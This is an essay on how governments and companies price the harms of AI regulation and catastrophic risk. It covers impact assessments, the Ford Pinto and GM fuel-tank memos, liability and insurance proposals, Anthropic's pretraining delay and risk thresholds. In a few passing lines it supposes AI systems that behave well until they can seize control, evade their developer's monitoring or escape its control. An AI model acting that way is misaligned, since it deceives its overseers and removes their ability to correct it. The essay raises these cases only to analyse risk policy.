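In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broad rule against discrimination in health care. One provision requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the algorithms that guide patients' care use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The department estimated the costs of the rule as a whole in dollars, including staff training and new policies. It described the benefit of less discrimination in words, without a dollar value.

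Another 2024 rule requires the makers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools were developed and tested. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement, as part of a larger package of cuts that it said would save software developers money.

The federal proposal most directly concerned with catastrophic risk received the least analysis. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train the largest models to report to it every quarter, including on tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies and estimated the hours they would spend on the reports. Because so few companies were covered, the cost was far below the threshold for a full impact analysis, and the department did not have to estimate what the information would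 be worth. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

| Analysis | Priced | Only described | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (2021) | Compliance and checks, €200 million to €600 million a year | Safety, fundamental rights | General-purpose models, catastrophe |
| EU, Digital Omnibus (2025) | Savings of €297 million to €433 million a year | Later protection of rights | Number of people harmed during the delay, catastrophe |
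| UK evidence paper (2023) | Effects on the AI market, compliance, regulators' costs | Discrimination, manipulation, trade | Existential risk, except in a footnote |
| California (2024–2025) | Compliance, $3.5 billion in the first year before the cuts; cybercrime losses | Privacy, fairness of automated decisions | Catastrophe |
| US rule on health discrimination (2024) | Training, new policies | Less discrimination | Number of patients protected from biased algorithms |
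| US reporting proposal (2024) | Hours of paperwork | National security | Chance of a catastrophe, value of the reports |

All six analyses estimate what companies would have to do or could stop doing, and all but the last express most of that in money. Only California put a dollar value on a harm the rule would prevent, and it chose one already measured in dollars. None gives a value to an AI catastrophe or calculates how much the rule would have to reduce the risk of one to justify its costs.

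For several of these rules, it was reasonable to leave out catastrophic harms, since nobody expects a check on credit scoring software to prevent an engineered epidemic. The omission matters for general-purpose models, because preventing catastrophe is one of the main reasons to regulate them. The EU legislated on these models after it had finished its impact assessment, and the American proposal's cost was too low to require one.

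### Deaths from lost income

Some opponents of regulation reply that if analysts should count harms more fully, they should also count the deaths that regulation causes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* argues that rules cost money, and that people with less money spend less on safety and health. The think tank estimates that every $75 million of lost income causes about one death. On that estimate, a rule that costs more than $75 million per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents. Many AI rules aren't meant to save lives, so on this view they only cause deaths.

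By this measure, the imagined $2 billion AI rule would cause about 27 deaths a year. To offset them, it would have to lower the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by about 0.027 percentage points. The ordinary break-even calculation requires a much larger reduction, 0.15 points, because it allows spending of only about $13 million per death prevented. Any rule that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on the lives it saves therefore also passes the income test.

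The Competitive Enterprise Institute draws a stronger conclusion from an example in which a rule costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives in five years. At first the rule causes about 13 deaths. But companies would have invested $750 million of the money at 7 percent, so the loss grows faster than the amount of lost money that causes one death, which rises by only 2 percent a year. After about ten years, the think tank says, the deaths outnumber the lives saved.

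Its figures don't seem to support this. With simple compounding, the loss reaches about 19 deaths after ten years, and reaches 50 only after about 33 years. A bigger problem is that under these assumptions every rule with a one-time benefit eventually kills more people than it saves, however cheap it is, because the loss grows forever. The example also ignores that the 50 people whose lives the rule saved would have worked, saved and invested.

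The basic idea is sound, since money spent on compliance can't be spent on, say, a safer car. But a cost-benefit analysis already includes that money as a cost, so adding the deaths would count part of the loss twice. The size of the effect is also uncertain, as the think tank concedes. Poor people die younger, but illness also makes people poor, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The argument also supports regulation. If $75 million of compliance costs causes one death, then $75 million of losses that a rule would have prevented does too. Such losses could include the wages an applicant misses when biased software keeps them out of a job, or the ransom a company pays to hackers.

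### Could White House review block a frontier AI rule?

A 2024 inquiry, based on academic research and conversations with a few administrative lawyers, concluded that the requirement for cost-benefit analysis was unlikely to stop US rules on the most advanced AI models.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) records about 6 percent of the rules it reviews as withdrawn and formally returns fewer than 1 percent. It can demand changes if an analysis shows that a weaker rule would be better, but most analyses contain too little information to show this. In a sample of 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018, only 37 had figures for at least some costs and some benefits. If the president wants a rule, OIRA usually can't delay it for long.

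Courts strike down about 30 percent of the rules that opponents challenge, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the economics. In the most relevant precedent, from 2013, investment companies objected that a financial regulator had not quantified the benefit of collecting data that could help prevent another crisis. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the complaint because "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein has argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive in court without a break-even analysis. The 2013 ruling is more encouraging for an AI regulator than the fuel economy case, where the judges refused to accept a value of zero.

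Since the research for the inquiry was done, the *Loper Bright* decision has made judges less deferential to agencies, OIRA has begun reviewing independent regulators as well, and the return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4 has made a worldwide catastrophe count for much less in regulatory analysis.

The most important change is probably the budget for regulatory costs. The inquiry mentioned the possibility of a new budget but doubted that the one in Trump's first term had achieved much. Congress's auditors had found that eight of the nine deregulatory actions they examined from that time would probably have happened anyway. But the Coast Guard had given 13 planned projects a lower priority because of the budget. Agencies had to eliminate two rules for each new one under the first-term budget and must now eliminate ten, so the current budget is more likely to stop the $2 billion AI rule,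 however good the analysis.

The inquiry mainly concludes that a weak or missing estimate of catastrophic risk rarely stops a rule the president wants, and on that narrow question it still seems right. But the inquiry was written under an administration that favored regulation, and its reasoning also implies that a good estimate won't save a rule the president doesn't want.

### Proposals for better analyses

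The most detailed proposals for counting catastrophic risk in US rules came from the Institute for Law & AI, in a comment on the draft revision of Circular A-4. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed a footnote in the draft about catastrophic risks that could burden future generations, and asked the White House to go further:

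- Agencies should look at effects over a minimum period, and should count catastrophic risks as "important" and "likely" effects even if the probability is very low.
- They should treat future generations as a separate group when they report who gains and who loses.
- They should get better guidance on uncertain models and on the value of keeping options open.
- They should use lower discount rates for effects in the distant future, and a rate of zero in some cases of irreversible harm.
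- Any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk should get a full review, even if it costs little.

The last proposal is the most useful because it addresses what happened with the Commerce Department's reporting rule. An analysis of that rule could have estimated how much earlier the government would learn of a dangerous model and considered what it could do with the extra time.

The proposal for a zero discount rate is weaker. Winter and colleagues argue that a main reason for discounting, that people can invest a resource and have more of it later, doesn't apply when the resource is gone for good. That is true of an extinct species, but without discounting, a permanent loss has no finite total, so analysts must again choose a cut-off. Winter and colleagues also recommend the British discount rate as a model because it allows for catastrophe. But that allowance raises the rate, because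 a disaster might wipe out a project's benefits before anyone enjoys them. An official who used it to assess a rule against such a disaster would give the rule's future benefits less weight when the danger was greater.

The proposals have no official force because the government withdrew the revised circular in 2025. Agencies could still adopt most of them, since the 2003 version doesn't bar them from analysing a low-cost rule carefully or reporting effects on later generations.

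In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang say ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't suit AI rules, because costs and benefits are highly uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential". They consider break-even analysis and think it reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution. They also suggest treating a rule as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as the government learns more.

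This fits most AI rules because their costs largely end when the rule does, but it works only if officials collect evidence on both costs and benefits. The EU reopened its rules for high-risk systems before they took effect, so it had a survey of the costs companies expected but could not yet observe what harm the rules prevented. Governments should decide in advance what they will measure and what results would lead them to tighten or relax a rule.

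Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, propose a standardized system for tracking the harms that AI causes, with independent verification. If such a system recorded how often hiring software rejected people unlawfully, or how often AI helped in an attack on a hospital, the next impact analysis could at least quantify those harms. (For harms to rights, the European Commission has a method that grades them on four levels without numeric scores, as Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports.)

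Tracking can't supply the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but it could record near misses, such as a case where a model's safeguards blocked an attempt to get its help with a pathogen, or one where a system evaded its developer's monitoring. Aviation regulators have long learned from near collisions in the same way.

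## Should companies price the harms their AI systems may cause?

An AI developer decides how long to test a model, whom to sell it to and when to withdraw it, usually before any regulator has looked at it. It can weigh the costs and benefits of these decisions in dollars, but it tends to count only what it will have to pay, whereas a government tries to count harm to everyone its policy affects.

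Suppose a developer sells clinics a chatbot that overlooks a rare drug interaction. The flaw will probably kill ten patients, and fixing it would cost $40 million.

| | Government's sum | Company's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths | $130 million, at $13 million each | $12 million, if four families win $3 million each |
| Fine | Nothing | $1 million |
| Lost customers | Nothing | $10 million |
| Total harm | $130 million | $23 million |
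| Is the $40 million fix worth it? | Yes | No |

The government leaves out the fine because it only moves money from the company to the treasury. It also leaves out the lost customers because most of them switch to competitors. The company leaves out the six deaths that nobody traces to the chatbot.

A company's lost business can also be much larger than the harm it caused. In February 2023 an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, although the mistake injured nobody. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore guard against public embarrassment much more carefully than against deaths that are hard to trace.

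### What Ford's engineers calculated

The best-known case of a company pricing lives is the Ford Pinto, and the popular account of it is mostly wrong. In 1972 a nearly new Pinto stalled and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, according to Gavin's essay on the case. In the popular account, as told in bad.technology's *Ford Pinto's Fatal Fuel Tank Could Be Fixed for $11 Per Car*, Ford calculated that settling with victims would cost $49.5 million and adding an $11 part to every car would cost $137 million, so it chose to settle.

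Both totals come from a real memo, which two Ford employees wrote in 1973:

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit of preventing them** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | **$137 million** |

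Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary of the article on Overlawyered, a blog about litigation, the memo concerned American cars in general, not Pintos. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it for NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a rule on such leaks, and it contains no estimate of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure of $200,725, rounded down, most of which was lost earnings.

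The memo was therefore a small regulatory impact analysis by an opponent of the rule. Its main weakness was the low value it put on a death, which was the regulators' own figure at the time. The benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $690,000 per death. The value of a statistical life used in the United States today is about $2 million in 1973 prices.

Correcting the story doesn't clear Ford. Its crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and several possible improvements cost less than $16 a car. A 1971 company document recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to protect the tanks. The trial judge kept the 1973 memo out of evidence, but the jury still awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld that sum in 1981 and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and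 limbs against corporate profits".

### General Motors and the $2.40 car fire

A General Motors memo fits the popular story better. In June 1973, GM engineer Edward Ivey assumed that at most 500 people a year died in accidents where fuel from a GM car caught fire. He valued each death at $200,000, though he added that a human life is beyond value. He then divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on American roads, which gave about $2.40 a car. In a second calculation, he put the value of preventing all such fires at about $2.20 per new car.

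Both results cover only one year of driving, but a safer fuel tank lasts as long as the car. General Motors built about 5 million cars a year, so 500 deaths a year came to one death for every 10,000 cars built, or $20 a car over its lifetime at $200,000 per death. In a later lawsuit, lawyers for burn victims argued that a safer design would have cost $8.59 a car. Even at $200,000 per death, the design was worth its cost if it prevented at least 43 percent of the deaths, so the memo undervalued safety partly because of bad arithmetic.

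In that lawsuit, a Los Angeles jury in 1999 awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. This was then the largest such award in any personal injury case, though the judge reduced it to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* attributes the jury's award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and design costs.

### Do jurors punish the calculation?

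A company that wants to obey American negligence law has to make roughly this kind of comparison. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors react when a company prices the harms its products may cause. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each read about a car accident and decided whether the manufacturer should pay punitive damages, and how much. In some versions the company had done no risk analysis. In others it had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives at stake, and the value it gave to each life varied between versions.

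People awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed costs against risks, even if its analysis was sound. Using a higher value of life, as government agencies do, made the penalty larger. Viscusi explains this as anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Jurors may also want the award to exceed any sum the company had been prepared to accept. An award of $5 million looks severe if the company valued a death at $200,000, but it is less than the company's own figure if that was $13 million.

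The participants filled in a questionnaire without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors. Deliberation might not have helped the companies, though. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book of about twenty such experiments by Viscusi, Sunstein and others, which found that awards became larger and more erratic when people deliberated. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, the law professor Neil Vidmar argues that the book contains errors and overreaches. The US Supreme Court refused to rely on the research in 2008 because Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award over its Alaskan oil spill, had paid for part of it.

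In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thinks Viscusi's result is unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Besides the price, jurors may be responding to the fact that a company that has done the calculation knew about the danger and sold the car anyway. Knowing about a danger normally makes a wrong worse. But if jurors punish only companies that know, a company can reduce its risk of punishment by not looking for dangers.

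In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In a 2008 presentation, the company had told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in their reports. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) attributes the company's failure to think systematically about safety to the courts' hostility towards risk analysis. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, the most it could impose, which was less than $300,000 for each of the 124 deaths that the company's compensation fund eventually recognized.

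Viscusi proposes that companies use the government's value of a statistical life, then $9.1 million, and that the law protect their product risk analyses. He also proposes that regulators and courts base fines and punitive damages on that value. At that value, 124 deaths come to $1.1 billion, about 32 times the fine.

The higher value in this proposal is easier to accept than the legal protection. Broad protection could let a company hide that it knew its product would kill people and left it unchanged. It would be better to protect an analysis only if the company counted every expected victim, including those who would never sue, and made the changes that the analysis supported. Ivey's memo would have failed that test. The developer in the chatbot example would qualify if it used the government's calculation and paid for the $40 million fix.

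### Deaths and dollars as a threshold

AI developers and legislators already use dollar amounts to describe catastrophes, but mainly to define which harms are serious enough to trigger special duties.

| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Or damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
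| New York's RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |

In California the harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

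Either of California's thresholds, 50 people or $1 billion, is enough to trigger the duty, and neither can offset the other. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people to get $20 million a person therefore doesn't give a price for a life. Suppose releasing a model would earn $2 billion and lead to an incident that killed 100 people. At $13 million per death, the deaths would cost $1.3 billion, which is less than the earnings, so the release would pass. Under a severity threshold, 100 deaths count as a catastrophe whatever the developer earns.

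A threshold therefore avoids trading lives for profit, but it doesn't settle what the developer must do. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. They don't have to keep the risk below any particular level. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as transparency laws. The penalty for a violation in California is at most $1 million, one-thousandth of the damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

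The line is also crude, because an incident that kills 40 people and causes little property damage falls below it, while one that kills 60 counts the same as one that kills 6 million. None of the definitions gives a probability. California's covers any "foreseeable and material risk", so the developer has to decide how small a chance it can ignore.

Costs and benefits can still affect the decision to release a model. As first passed, the RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and American courts often judge what is reasonable by comparing the risk with the cost of avoiding it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model, but lets it adjust them if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

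### Making a company pay for a risk it can't cover

If courts made companies pay for all the harm they caused, a company's cost-benefit calculation would come much closer to a government's. This can work for ordinary accidents, but it fails for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do about $1.3 trillion of damage, ten times as much. Shareholders would also lose their shares, but nobody could make them pay the rest.

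The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed answer to this problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller, related accident leads to a lawsuit. He would hold developers strictly liable, meaning that they pay even if they were careful, and add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk, which is the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

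Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The damage would be $13 trillion, so the expected loss is $130 million, almost none of which the company would ever pay. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of letting someone carry out a small poisoning that does $50 million of harm. The court sets the punitive damages so that

punitive damages = expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of the smaller accident

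which gives $130 million ÷ 0.01, or $13 billion. When the developer decides whether to release the model, it faces a 1 in 100 chance of paying $13 billion. That has an expected cost of $130 million, the same as the risk it imposes on everyone else.

This is elegant, but it depends on smaller accidents being fairly likely. If the chance of the poisoning were 1 in 10,000, the formula would require $1.3 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. With $131 billion available, it could pay only if the chance were at least about 1 in 1,000. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize control might cause no smaller accident at all.

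Weil's proposal would also change American law considerably. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and he would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but here they are 260 times. Like a regulator, the trial court would also have to estimate the unknown probability of the epidemic. Judges or a specialist agency might estimate it better than jurors. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) reports an experiment in which mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

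Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because no victims, courts or companies would be left. A rational company that considered only lawsuits would therefore treat a small chance of extinction as less costly than a small chance of being sued over a data leak. Its executives have a strong personal reason to be careful, since they would die too. But each of them would lose only their own life and may gain a fortune by taking the risk, and the other 8 billion people at risk have no say.

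Weil's method can still make companies pay for extinction risk in advance, when their AI systems cause smaller accidents. The payments would be very large even for tiny risks. If only the lives of Americans alive today are counted, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $440 million.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a weaker form of liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that AI companies should answer for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with new AI laws shouldn't shield them. Under that standard, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the risk that remains. Amodei also thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees.

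### Can insurers set the price?

Insurance could help by turning a rare loss into a yearly premium. If the law required developers to insure against harm to other people, insurers would have a reason to inspect the developers' safeguards and charge careless companies more. The premium would put a price on the harm without the company having to write its own analysis. Weil recommends such a requirement, with more cover for more dangerous systems.

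Insurers can price these harms only up to the sum they can pay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus in October 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has also promised to cover some losses without limit.

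Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. It focuses on investors because securities law requires a company to tell them how they might lose money.

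Nuclear power has had the same problem since the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large American reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses. A similar scheme for AI would pay victims of a medium-sized disaster and give developers a reason to watch one another. But $16 billion is just over 1 percent of the damage from the epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so the premiums would reflect only a small part of that risk.

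### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made a costly decision about catastrophic risk without publishing a dollar estimate of the potential harms. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company would use the weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

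Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

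Amodei explains the delay without pricing any harm, estimating how much the delay would lower the risk, or saying what it would cost the company. Amodei measures the sacrifice only in time, calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company can therefore act on a grave risk without pricing it, and in this case the company did more than the law required. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI is like a roll of dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers do. That is true, but it is not a reason against pricing the change in risk that a delay causes.

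Without the missing numbers, it is hard to judge whether six weeks was the right length. Suppose the delay cost $1 billion. With the lives of all Americans valued at $4,400 trillion, it was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 4.4 million. For shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion who counted only their own possible losses, it had to lower that chance by at least 1 in 1,000. Investors could therefore see a delay as a waste even when it is easily justified for the public. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, though the price may have risen for other reasons.

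In an outside estimate, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland expects this wait, if continued, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would gain about two months. These estimates leave out the two benefits that Anthropic gave as its reasons, better protection against theft and better alignment.

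Publishing a price would also have been legally risky. If Anthropic had written that another six weeks would save some number of expected lives but wasn't worth the lost revenue, that document could one day have reached a jury, as Ivey's memo did. Executives who know about Ford and General Motors have good reason not to write this down, even if they have done the calculation privately.

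## What can be used instead of a dollar figure?

A regulator or company that refuses to price deaths and violated rights still has to decide how much safety is enough, because it can nearly always buy a little more. The alternatives to pricing make that decision in different ways, but most of them still imply a rate of exchange between harm and money, often one that nobody chose.

### Banning the practice

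The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, companies in the EU may not build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. EU bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

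A ban doesn't require a dollar figure when the practice has almost no legitimate use. For example, regulators don't have to estimate what a fake nude is worth to the person who ordered it.

When a banned practice also does some good, its benefits still have to be weighed against its harms, but this can be done without dollar values. The AI Act bars police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding abducted people, preventing an imminent threat to life and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Before using an exception, the police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and compare it with the consequences for everyone's rights.

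As with hidden bias in hiring, a ban doesn't determine how much to spend looking for violations. A government that decides not to hire another team of inspectors has limited what it will pay to protect the victims.

For catastrophic risk, campaigners have called for similar bans, known as red lines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes one such campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. A red line works well for an action that someone can simply not take, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but less well for an outcome, such as an AI system helping to kill thousands of people. A developer can't know before release that a model will never do that, so someone has to decide how small the chance must be.

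### Standards that ignore the cost

Congress can also order an agency to protect people without considering the cost. The Clean Air Act tells EPA to set national air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider the cost of meeting these standards when it sets them. Industry groups had argued that expensive standards could close factories and impoverish workers, and so harm health. The Court agreed that this could happen, but found that Congress had known about the risk and addressed it in other parts of the law.

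Ozone and fine particles may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so a standard based only on health would have to be zero, and most industry would have to shut down. The Court said that EPA must choose a level "not lower or higher than is necessary", and that Congress didn't have to specify how much harm is too much.

Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, tried to explain how EPA could choose. He wrote that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk and that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk that would make drinking water unsafe. EPA can therefore consider which risks the public ordinarily tolerates. But people presumably tolerate more risk from football because they enjoy it and making it safer would mean giving up part of the game, so an agency that relies on the public's tolerance is using a judgement that already includes benefits and costs.

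Costs can also affect decisions after the standard is set. States may consider them when choosing how to cut pollution, and EPA can give areas more time to comply. In 1981 Congress gave steelmakers up to three extra years. During a delay, people breathe the same dirty air as they would under a weaker standard.

Some of the companies in the case suspected that EPA was already secretly considering costs. The Court replied that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the standards, not to change the law. Officials who have a price in mind must therefore keep quiet about it, and nobody can check whether it is sensible.

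The best argument for ignoring costs is that early estimates can be badly wrong. In 1970 Congress demanded a 90 percent cut in pollution from cars, and a senator warned that this could force the industry out of existence. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter. Safety testing for AI is also young, and a strict standard might make it much cheaper. But an AI regulator would face the same problem EPA has with ozone, because no amount of testing can reduce the chance of an engineered epidemic to zero.

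### Limits on acceptable risk

Aviation regulators state how much risk is acceptable. Under a US Federal Aviation Administration standard, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calculates that this limit equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

Regulators got this number from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the plane's own systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures combined. Regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit among them, which allowed each one to occur once in a billion flight hours. A plane was therefore safe enough if its risk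 was roughly no worse than what people already accepted when they flew.

The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a comparison of safety standards posted on the forum LessWrong, a failure that could kill a small number of people may happen up to 100 times as often as a catastrophic one. This ratio compares the two harms without putting a dollar value on either.

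The risk at the limit can also be given a dollar value. Suppose a failure whose probability is right at the limit would kill 150 people. At $13 million per death, the expected loss is about $2 per flight hour, or $146,000 over a plane's life of 75,000 hours. A cost-benefit analysis would recommend any fix that removed the risk for less than that. If the limit is the only rule, the manufacturer must fix a risk slightly above it whatever the cost, even $100 million, but needn't spend even $1,000 to fix one slightly below it.

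Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) avoids this jump. It expects companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

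In difficult cases, companies convert the risk into money. A draft of HSE's advice, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), works through the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for 25 years.

| Casualties in an explosion | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1.25 million | £6,250 |
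| 40 major injuries | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| 200 minor injuries | £11,000 | £550 |
| **Total** | | **£8,200** |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the company to spend up to £8,200 to eliminate the risk. The checklist multiplies this by ten because the explosion would be so severe, so the company might have to spend about £82,000. HSE has no formula for the multiplier. According to HSE's principles for this kind of analysis, its nuclear inspectors have used multipliers of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

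This rule sets an explicit price per death and simply raises it, in this case from £1.25 million to £12.5 million. With the same tenfold multiplier, the hypothetical $2 billion AI rule would only have to prevent one epidemic with 100,000 deaths every 6,500 years, instead of every 650 years.

The British method lets a company count only its own costs, which would cause trouble for AI. A developer couldn't count the harm to patients who wait longer for a drug because of a safety test. The rule keeps companies from inventing costs to other people as an excuse, but it also leaves out real harms like this delay.

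### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to define when severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Most have done so with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should first decide how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle most release decisions, so they would use risk thresholds to set better capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those. They also recognize that choosing a risk threshold involves trade-offs over the value of life and the cost of safeguards. Whoever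 sets the damage level and the percentage-point limit makes those trade-offs, but may not write them down.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an illustrative limit of a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would permit about one such attack a decade, and a reader can't tell why it is 10 percent and not 1. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, and CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly do the same for nuclear power, food and medicines.

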